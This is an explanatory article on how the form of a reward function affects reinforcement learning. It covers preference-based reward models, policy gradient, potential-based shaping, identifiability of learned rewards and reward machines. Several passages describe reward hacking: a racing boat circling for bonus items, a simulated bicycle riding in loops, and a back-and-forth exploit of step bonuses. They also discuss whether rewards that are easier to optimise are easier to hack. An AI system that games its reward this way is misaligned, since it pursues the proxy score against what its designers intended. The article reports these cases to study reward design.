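# How the representation of a reward function affects optimisation difficulty and reward hacking

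## What a reward representation is and what makes a reward hard to optimise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to increase that number. Game-playing programs, walking robots and chatbots have all learned this way. To supply the reward, a designer must turn a goal, such as winning a race or giving a helpful answer, into arithmetic, and there is nearly always more than one way to do it. The reward representation is the form the goal takes in numbers: which of several equivalent functions the designer uses, its scale and granularity, and the model that computes it. Two representations of the same goal can differ greatly in how fast a system improves on them and in how much harm their errors do.

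### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the transition is the physics that determines the next temperature. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

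Rewards arrive over time, so the quantity to maximise is the return, $G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much higher the expected return is if the system takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The policy ordering ranks all policies by their expected return.

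Language models usually learn in a much simpler setting. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends when the answer is scored. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is no need to model transitions or use a discount. When a model runs commands over many turns, the episode again has multiple actions with transitions between states.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

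For some tasks, a person can write the reward by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker, whose reward adds up survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for effort. Nobody has such a formula for how helpful an answer is, so training maximises a proxy reward instead of the true reward, the function that expresses what people want.

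The usual proxy is a reward model. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then take a language model, attach a small linear layer that outputs a single number, and fit it to these choices. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

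Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all recorded pairs. The loss for one pair is 0.69 when the scores tie, about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, and about 3.05 when it trails by 3.

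Lambert points out that only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore do not fully determine the representation. Neither does ranking accuracy, the most common test of a finished reward model, which measures the share of answer pairs that the model orders as the true reward does and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

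### How policy gradient uses the score

A policy network outputs a raw number, or logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits $\theta$ into probabilities: $\pi(a)=e^{\theta_a}/\sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. A language model does this token by token. Policy gradient then shifts the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward,

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

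which in practice means sampling some answers, making the better-than-average ones more likely and the others less likely. If each answer has its own logit, the slope for answer $a$ is simply $\pi(a)A(a)$, its probability times its advantage. Much of what follows comes out of that product. An excellent answer that the policy almost never produces hardly moves.

Most training on human preferences also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective, for each prompt, as

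$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A large $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best attainable policy as dividing $\lambda$ by ten, so rescaling the reward can change the policy that training produces. Lambert notes that many recent runs on problems with checkable answers drop the KL penalty.

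### The choices inside a representation

Several decisions hide in the word "representation", and they overlap somewhat.

Choosing a representation partly means choosing among reward functions that express the same goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions equivalent when they rank the policies in the same order (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*). Doubling every reward gives an equivalent function. So does potential shaping, in which the designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds to each reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

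Multiplying all scores by the same positive factor preserves the ordering of policies, but a nonlinear transformation can change it, because expected return is an average. Suppose one policy always gives an answer that scores 4, while another gives answers that score 0 or 10 with equal chance, for an average of 5. If each score is replaced by its square root, the first policy averages 2 and the second about 1.6. The order of the policies is reversed even though the answers keep their ranking. Rewards also differ in granularity. For example, a coding task can reward only passing all the tests, or it can reward the fraction passed.

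The designer can also choose whether to give reward at every step or only at the end. Yu and colleagues contrast a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 everywhere else with one that equals minus the distance to the goal at each step. The distance-based reward gives constant guidance, but it may also change the goal if a wall blocks the straight line to the target.

A designer must also choose what information the reward can depend on. A function of the current state and action cannot favour visiting one place before another unless the state records the order of visits. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Abel and colleagues that such functions cannot express every ordering of policies. They also cite work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that, under suitable assumptions, maximising a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.

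The last part is the model that computes the score. It may be a formula, a program that runs tests, a language model with a linear layer on top, or a language model that writes a verdict. One family of methods uses the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model.

### Four kinds of difficulty

People may mean different things when they call a reward hard to optimise. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) distinguishes bad local optima from poor exploration, the insensitivity of nearly deterministic softmax policies, and the choice of gradient estimator. A slightly different grouping suits the study of rewards.

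A reward can be hard to optimise because its objective landscape, the surface of expected reward over the policy's parameters, is flat in places. Policy gradient climbs this surface by following the local slope, which can be close to zero even where reward is far from its maximum. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the reward variance is low, meaning that the answers a policy is likely to give all receive nearly the same score, even if the reward model orders every pair correctly. For a pass-or-fail reward, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the length of the gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of success on the prompt. The square root is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.1 when $p = 0.01$.

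Long tasks can be much harder to optimise. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of four actions leads forward. If the policy chooses that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the exact gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ in magnitude once the chain is long enough. At $H=600$ that is below $10^{-71}$, even though the policy's return is at least 75 below the best possible.

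A reward may also be too rare to find by exploration. This problem is distinct from the previous one, though the two often occur together, as they do in the chain. If a success occurs once in a thousand attempts and gives a reward of 1,000, the exact slope towards it is about 1 by the product rule above, which is large enough to be useful. But a batch of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing a success, however large the reward is.

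Many language-model training runs sample a group of answers per prompt and compare each with the group average, so a group in which every answer fails gives no gradient. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a prompt with a one-in-two chance of success needs three samples on average before a non-zero gradient appears. The same calculation gives about 100 samples when the chance is one in a hundred. Late in training, around 20% of prompts in that study still produced only failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench collection. The engineers stabilised the run, but after 146 steps only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

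Stalling at a mediocre solution is a different problem, because the policy does find reward, but less than it could. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, work through an example with three options that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and have starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward at the start is about 0.15, so both good options have large advantages. But the second is five times as likely as the best, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. The policy moves towards the 0.9 option and takes over 7,000 iterations to escape it, even with exact gradients. Near that trap, the best option becomes more likely relative to the second only if it is at least four times as likely as the worst. If the second option paid 0.5 instead, their formula would lower this threshold to 0.4 times. The options rank the same in both cases, so the difference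 in the trap's width comes entirely from the spacing of the rewards.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Razin and colleagues consider it a minor issue there, since language models rarely put almost all their probability on one output. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It analyses a reward that gives full credit for success, partial credit for a fallback that makes no progress on the task, and none for an error. A policy can end up always falling back, and the gradient then shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. This can happen even when the policy spreads its probability over many different wordings of the fallback.

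The remaining difficulty is noise in the gradient estimate. Training cannot score every possible answer, so it estimates the gradient from a sample, and the estimate varies around the true value. Lambert notes that this noise grows when rewards are sparse. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score of the other answers to the prompt, reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. Giving a reward only at the end makes the noise worse in long tasks. In the bug-fixing run, one final score covered about ten commands, with no indication of which had mattered. Gradient noise differs from reward variance, which is a spread of scores that training needs.

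Optimisation can settle on a worse reward even without gradient noise, which is often blamed for poor results. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) used exact gradients in a five-by-five grid with a better reward in one corner and a worse one in another. About 25% of random starts still finished at the worse reward. The grid is too small to show how this difficulty compares with noise in a large model.

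The choices of representation bear on these difficulties unequally:

| Choice | Acts mainly on | How |
|---|---|---|
| Which equivalent function | Rarity, noise | Potential shaping shifts every policy's expected return equally, so the exact slope stays put, but single steps carry earlier information |
| Scale and shape | Flatness, stalling | Wider gaps between likely answers steepen the slope; the spacing of good and mediocre outcomes sets the size of traps |
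| Timing | Rarity, noise | Payment along the way can arrive before the first full success and can point to the step that earned it |
| What the reward can refer to | Rarity | A reward can pay for partial progress only if its inputs register that progress |
| Which model computes it | Flatness | Models with equal ranking accuracy can spread their scores very differently |

### Reward hacking and the question at issue

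Reward hacking occurs when proxy reward rises while true reward falls. A well-known case, cited by Skalse and colleagues, is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The bonus items provided the kind of early, frequent reward that a designer might add when rewards are otherwise rare.

It is unclear whether making a reward easier to optimise also makes it easier to hack. Razin and colleagues treat the two as separate properties. In their account, reward variance determines how steep the optimisation landscape is, and accuracy determines how well increases in the reward track the intended goal, so a designer could improve one without changing the other. Lambert expects a connection, reasoning that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward function whose surface is smooth. A test would have to separate two possible effects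 of a steeper proxy. It may lead to hacking after fewer training steps merely because all of training moves faster, or it may do more damage at the same distance from the starting model. Only the second effect would count against the representation itself.

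## Reward functions that rank policies identically but differ in learning speed

Multiplying a reward by a positive number and potential shaping both leave the policy ordering unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that only one other kind of change does the same. Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these operations turns one into the other:

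- positive scaling
- potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$
- redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same.

The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which the system can reach every state. It holds the transition probabilities and the discount factor fixed.

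Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal chance, and the reward is 1 in either room. Redistributing the reward to 0 in A and 2 in B, or to −98 in A and 100 in B, keeps the average at 1. Every policy has the same expected return under all three versions, but a learner needs far more samples to estimate the average in the last one.

Adding a constant to every reward is a form of potential shaping if the task never ends. In a task that can end, a positive constant gives the system an incentive to last longer and a negative one gives it an incentive to finish early, so the policy ordering can change.

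A designer who only needs to preserve the optimal policy can change the reward in more ways than one who must preserve the whole ranking of policies, since lowering the reward for a wrong action does not change which action is right. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping and showed that it preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. But training often ends before it reaches the optimal policy, so preserving the whole ranking is safer.

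### Why the potential cancels out

The proof for potential shaping is a short sum. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the shaped return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. Potentials cancel this way at every intermediate state, so only those of the first and last states remain. The last one vanishes if the episode ends in a state with zero potential, or if it goes on forever with $\gamma<1$ and bounded potentials. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy because the policy doesn't affect the starting state.

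In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, Klassen (2016) points out that potential shaping shifts values in the same way in every state and for every policy, optimal or not. The value of a state $s$ and the expected return from each action in it both fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage does not change. If the reward is also scaled by a positive factor, the return changes only by that factor and a constant for each starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the converse: any such change in the return comes from potential shaping and scaling.

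Policy gradient depends on the reward only through the advantage, so potential-based shaping leaves the exact gradient unchanged too. Shaping therefore cannot fix a flat objective, and in the long chain that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the exact gradient would be just as tiny with any potential. Shaping can only help a learner that works from samples, by changing how much it learns from each sample.

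### A corridor with five states

In one example, a system moves along a corridor with states 0 to 4 and a goal beyond state 4. It starts in state 0 and can step forward or back, but stepping back from state 0 leaves it there. The only reward is 1 for stepping from state 4 to the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. The optimal value of a state, meaning the best expected return from there, is 1 for state 4, 0.9 for state 3, and so on down to 0.656 for state 0. These values can be used as the potential, with 0 at the goal.

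| State | Potential | Shaped reward, step forward | Shaped reward, step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.066 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.139 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.190 |

For example, a step back from state 3 scores $0.9\times0.81-0.9=-0.171$. The step into the goal scores $1+0-1=0$.

A system that moves at random needs 30 steps on average to reach the goal, and under the original reward every step before the last scores 0. Under the shaped reward, even the first step away from the goal is penalised. A system could therefore ignore all later rewards and still choose the right action every time by picking the one with the higher immediate reward.

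A mistake lowers the total return by the same amount under both rewards. Suppose the system steps back once from state 3 and then continues to the goal, taking seven steps instead of five. Its original return falls by 0.125, from 0.656 to 0.531. Its shaped return also falls by 0.125, from 0 to −0.125, because the −0.171 reward for stepping back is discounted by three steps. Under the original reward, however, the drop appears only when the episode ends.

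A designer who knows the optimal values has already solved the task, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues used in a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. A move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried a potential half that size.

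### Shaping as a starting guess

Many learners estimate values during training. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action in each state. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives the shaped reward. The other starts with each Q-value equal to the potential of its state and receives the original reward. If both go through the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts at every step.

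The proof is by induction. Suppose the two learners have made the same changes so far, and write $\Delta$ for the total change to an entry. The first learner's next correction is proportional to

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\Delta(s',a')-\Delta(s,a)$$

The second learner has no potentials in its reward, but it has them in its table, so its correction is proportional to

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[\Phi(s')+\Delta(s',a')\big]-\big[\Phi(s)+\Delta(s,a)\big]$$

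The two learners' errors are equal because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action and can be taken outside the maximum. In the corridor, the first step back from state 3 gives both learners an error of −0.171. One receives it as a reward, while the other gets it by subtracting its current entry of 0.9 from a new estimate of 0.729.

The two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. Most rules for choosing actions use only the differences between Q-values, so both learners behave alike under those rules. Wiewiora concludes that with a table it is simpler to set the starting values than to shape the reward. Shaping may still be useful with continuous states, where there is no table to fill in.

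This equivalence also shows how a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites results on tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly. If the starting values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, polynomial time is enough. An action with an inflated value turns out worse than expected when the learner tries it, so the learner moves on to others. When values are too low, the learner can spend a long time repeating the first action that turns out slightly better than its estimated value.

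Suppose someone sets the corridor's potentials in reverse, giving states 0 to 4 the values 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. A step back from state 3 then scores 0 and a step forward scores −0.139. The policy ordering is still correct. For example, walking straight to the goal returns −0.344, while staying in state 0 forever returns −1. But the reward that makes up for the steps forward comes only at the goal, and until then a step back scores higher than a step forward.

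### How much a good guess saves

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, calculated how much a rough guess of the optimal values can reduce training. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Without such a guess, this kind of algorithm may have to visit every state.

The analysis assumes a finite set of states and actions, episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. The designer supplies a guess $\tilde V(s)$ of the optimal value $V^*(s)$ and a number $\beta\ge 1$ such that $V^*(s)\le\beta\tilde V(s)$ in every state. The modified algorithm scales the exploration bonus by $\tilde V$ instead of by the largest possible return, and it caps the estimated value of each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

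The cap lets the algorithm rule out actions early. Suppose a state is worth 0.8, and one of its actions gives no reward and leads to a state with a guessed value of 0.4. With $\beta=1.5$, that action can be worth at most 0.6, so the algorithm soon stops choosing it. It also stops searching states that can be reached only through such actions. With $\beta=2.5$, the limit is 1.0, and the algorithm cannot rule the action out this way.

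Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning as the regret summed over $T$ episodes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its main term is at most of order

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest guessed value, $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ is the number of states still in the search and $|A|$ is the number of actions. A further term grows only logarithmically with $T$. A standard bound for the unmodified algorithm has $H^2$ in place of $H\beta\tilde V_{\max}$ and counts every state. For an episode of 100 steps with a single reward of 1, an accurate guess and $\beta=1.5$, the factor falls from 10,000 to 150. Part of that saving comes simply from knowing that the total reward is small. If the guess also rules out half the states, the bound shrinks by another factor of about 1.4.

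These are upper bounds, so the gap between them does not prove an equal gap in practice. In simulations in small mazes, with guesses made by randomly distorting the true optimal values, the modified algorithm had lower regret than plain UCBVI. The cap usually contributed more to this improvement than the scaled bonus. The gain was much larger in a double corridor, where the guess ruled out a long wrong branch, than in a single corridor with no branches. Performance changed little between $\beta=1.2$ and $\beta=1.5$ but got worse when $\beta$ was very large, especially in the corridors.

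The algorithm never adds a potential to the reward. The theorem therefore measures how much the information in a good potential helps a learner designed to use it, and an ordinary learner with a shaped reward may benefit less. Gupta and colleagues remark that practitioners rarely use pure potential shaping. Most use handcrafted rewards that may change the optimal policy.

### When data fit several equivalent rewards

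A designer who writes a reward by hand can choose among equivalent versions. When the reward is learned, the data often don't determine which one is learned. This problem is called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes what different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited examples.

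| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by an expert whose errors follow a known softmax rule | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and changes to rewards the system can never reach |
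| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Changes to rewards for impossible transitions |

Comparisons of fragments are so informative because a fragment can be as short as a single step, which makes it possible to infer the reward for each step. Whole episodes can be compared only by their total reward, and potential shaping doesn't change the differences between those totals.

Noise in the comparisons helps the learner estimate the gap between two scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make fewer mistakes as this gap grows, so their error rate indicates its size. If they never made mistakes, the data would contain only the order of the scores. That may not be enough when outcomes are random, because the learner also has to weigh a small chance of a large gain against a safe, smaller one. This estimate relies on the errors following the assumed formula, which human choices do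 only roughly.

In the corridor, the original and shaped rewards predict the same comparisons between whole episodes, so a reward learned from those comparisons could match either of them, or the backwards version. Which one it matches depends on the starting weights, the architecture and any penalty on large scores. A typical reward model for a language model avoids this ambiguity by design because it gives one score at the end of the answer and spreads no credit over the earlier tokens.

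The choice among equivalent versions does not affect the final ranking of policies when planning in the same environment, but it can matter a great deal if the environment changes. In the gamble with rooms A and B, suppose the action now always leads to A. Its average reward is then 1, 0 or −98, depending on which of the three equivalent versions the learner found. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a data source cannot detect redistribution, the learned average reward can take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. This result applies to rewards that depend on the next state. Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the ordering of policies under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount stays the same.

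Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward if the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness whose weight is known. Equivalent reward functions can assign very different values, so comparing two learned rewards number by number is misleading. The distance measures in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) remove these differences before comparing rewards, as a later section explains.

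### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee fails if the last potential in the sum does not vanish. Suppose the corridor also has an exit one step back from state 0, which ends the episode with no reward. If the exit has a potential of 1, leaving at once adds 0.9 to the return, more than the 0.656 for walking to the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) cites work by Grześ showing that in finite episodes, the potential of every terminal state must be zero. A time limit can cause the same error if it cuts an episode off in a state with non-zero potential and the learner treats that state as terminal.

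Müller and Kudenko cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee can survive a potential that changes over time. The cancellation still requires the amount subtracted on leaving a state to match the amount added on entering it. For example, if an update lowers state 3's potential from 0.9 to 0.5 while the system is in that state, the system gains 0.9 on entering but loses only 0.5 on leaving.

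Letting the potential depend on the policy under evaluation is even riskier. If the potential is the policy's own value function, shaping subtracts each policy's true return from itself, so every policy has a shaped return of zero. A learner can avoid this by holding the potential fixed while it compares policies.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists other parts of modern training that can interfere with shaping, including stored experience, learned value estimates and reward normalisation. Stored experience, for example, may contain shaping terms from an outdated potential. How fast a potential can change before it destabilises the learner is still unresolved.

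Limited training also weakens the guarantee. The policy ordering stays correct, but a learner that runs out of training time keeps whatever policy it has reached. With the backwards potential in the corridor, that policy may well be to stay near state 0.

Bonuses that do not have the potential form are not guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies. In their first experiments for *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a system for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The system rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it gained reward when riding towards the goal and lost none when riding away.

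Klassen uses a smaller version of the problem, in which every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Going forward and back again gains 2 points and then loses 1. With no discount, the system can repeat this until it has earned more than it would from reaching the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give the same bonus for a step forward but take 3 away for a step back, so the round trip loses 2 points. Clipping negative rewards to zero would bring back the bicycle problem. Rewarding the system with the potential itself at every step, instead of the change in it, also stops the bonuses from cancelling, as a later section on reward hacking discusses.

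### Potentials from learned models

The guarantee makes potential shaping attractive when the advice may be wrong. Müller and Kudenko tested this on simulated robot arms that had to open a window, press a button or move kitchen objects. The task reward was 1 for each step once the object was in place and 0 before that. They showed pairs of images to small vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, squashed its scores to between 0 and 0.9, and used the results as the potential. When the potential changed, they recalculated the shaping terms in the stored experience.

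The models' judgements were often wrong, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, while always picking the first image would have scored 49.5%. In the five tasks where the models did better than that, shaping still sped up learning compared with the task reward alone. Adding the learned score directly to the task reward worked about as well as shaping in two of these tasks, but in the other three it interfered with learning and could lead to worse final policies. In the two tasks with accuracy near chance, shaping helped only slightly but did no harm.

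Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a labeller of known accuracy and trained 20 times at each setting on a door-opening task. Mostly wrong labels slowed early learning, but the system learned the task even when every label was wrong. All the shaped runs eventually did better than the unshaped ones. They suggest that any shaping may make the system explore more, so some of the benefit may depend little on the quality of the labels.

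Potential-based shaping does not always speed up learning much. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found it only marginally faster than ordinary shaping. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, so they should need less tuning.

For language models, the effect of potential shaping depends on what counts as a step. If the whole answer is one action with one score, shaping subtracts the same number from every answer to a prompt. Comparing each answer's score with the group average then cancels that number, so the shaping has no effect.

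Potential-based shaping can affect language model training when each token is treated as a step. If the learner scores each token by the total reward from that token to the end of the answer, the potential acts as a baseline that reduces noise but adds no information about progress. Shaping can have a larger effect when the learner relies on value estimates for unfinished answers, because the potential serves as an initial estimate, much as it does in Q-learning. Most step-level rewards for language models, covered in a later section, are not potential-based and can change the goal.

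*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) proposes one potential of this kind. A model is trained to estimate, at each token, how much of the answer is still to come. Each token receives a reward of $-(1-\gamma)$, so an answer with $n$ tokens left has a discounted value of $-(1-\gamma^n)$, which rises towards 0 as the end approaches. With this value as the potential, a token that brings the end one token closer, as predicted, earns $1-\gamma$, and a token that starts a long detour earns less or loses reward. The potential terms still cancel over the whole answer, so unlike a length penalty, the potential would not make short answers more valuable. Zhang and colleagues tested the model for predicting and controlling length, and left reinforcement learning with it to future work.

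## Rewards written as state scores, automata or program code

The simplest reward function gives a score to each action in each state. Researchers call such a reward Markov because it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Most learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, but some tasks do not fit this form.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take different actions in the two states.

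Suppose the system alternates between the two states whichever action it takes. Its return is then the sum of $a_1$ or $a_2$, depending on its action in the first state, and $b_1$ or $b_2$, depending on its action in the second. The acceptable policies have returns $a_1+b_2$ and $a_2+b_1$, and the unacceptable ones have returns $a_1+b_1$ and $a_2+b_2$. The two returns in each pair add up to the same total, so if both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones do too.

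A more familiar example is the task of moving across a grid in a constant direction, where any of the four directions is acceptable. A reward based only on the current square and move is the same whether or not that move repeats the previous one.

To see how often such tasks arise, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. If the designer knows how the environment works, a linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

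These counterexamples do not establish a general rule, but *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the system could do as well as what it does.

One remedy is to add information to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their own counterexamples this way. On the grid, the state could include the direction of the first move, and the reward could then penalise moves in any other direction.

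### Reward machines

Hand-written reward functions are programs, yet learning algorithms usually treat them as black boxes that return numbers. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving the learner access to the reward function's structure. A reward machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them when certain events occur. A labelling function turns each step in the environment into a list of events, such as picking up coffee. The automaton then changes state if those events trigger a transition, and outputs a reward.

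Their main example is an office laid out as a grid. The system has to fetch coffee and deliver it to a desk without stepping on any decorations. In the version used by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, the automaton has two states and an end:

| Automaton state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no coffee yet | Reaches the coffee | B | 0 |
| A: no coffee yet | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
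| A: no coffee yet | Anything else, including reaching the desk | A | 0 |
| B: has coffee | Reaches the desk | End | 1 |
| B: has coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| B: has coffee | Anything else | B | 0 |

Reaching the desk gives a reward of 1 when the automaton is in state B and 0 when it is in state A, so the reward depends on what happened earlier. The reward is still Markov if the learner's state is defined as the grid square together with the automaton state. Any standard algorithm can learn the task from these pairs.

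An automaton with a single state can reproduce any Markov reward. With more states, it can also express sequences, loops and conditions. For the constant-direction task, the automaton needs a start state, one state for each direction and an end state for failure. But a finite automaton cannot keep an unlimited count, so it cannot base the reward on the total number of times the system has visited a square.

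### Reusing one experience for every automaton state

Suppose the system reaches the desk before it has found any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning updates one entry in its table, the one for automaton state A, with a reward of 0. A learner with access to the automaton can also work out that the same step would have given a reward of 1 in state B, so it updates that entry too. If all entries start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, the Q-value of reaching the desk with coffee rises to 0.5 before the system has held coffee. Later steps spread this value to nearby squares, so the system may already have learned the way to the desk by the time it first finds coffee.

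The extra experiences are accurate because the automaton does not affect how the system moves. With a table of Q-values, the method therefore keeps Q-learning's guarantee of reaching an optimal policy, as long as the system continues to try every action in every state. The method requires an algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions. Basic policy gradient cannot use the extra experiences directly because it needs samples from the current policy.

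In the 2018 experiments, a learner that reused experience soon solved all four office tasks optimally, while plain Q-learning had not found an optimal policy after 50,000 steps. The gap was wider in a larger, Minecraft-like grid, where rewards were rarer.

In one experiment in the 2020 paper, a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With reuse, it completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without reuse was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

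The benefit of reuse depends on the task. In the lap task, a robot trying to reach one point will sometimes reach the other by accident, and reuse lets it learn from that accident. Toro Icarte and colleagues also designed a task where the robot had to pass a series of points and earned the large reward only at the last one. In that task, accidents rarely produced a reward in any automaton state, and reuse helped only in some runs.

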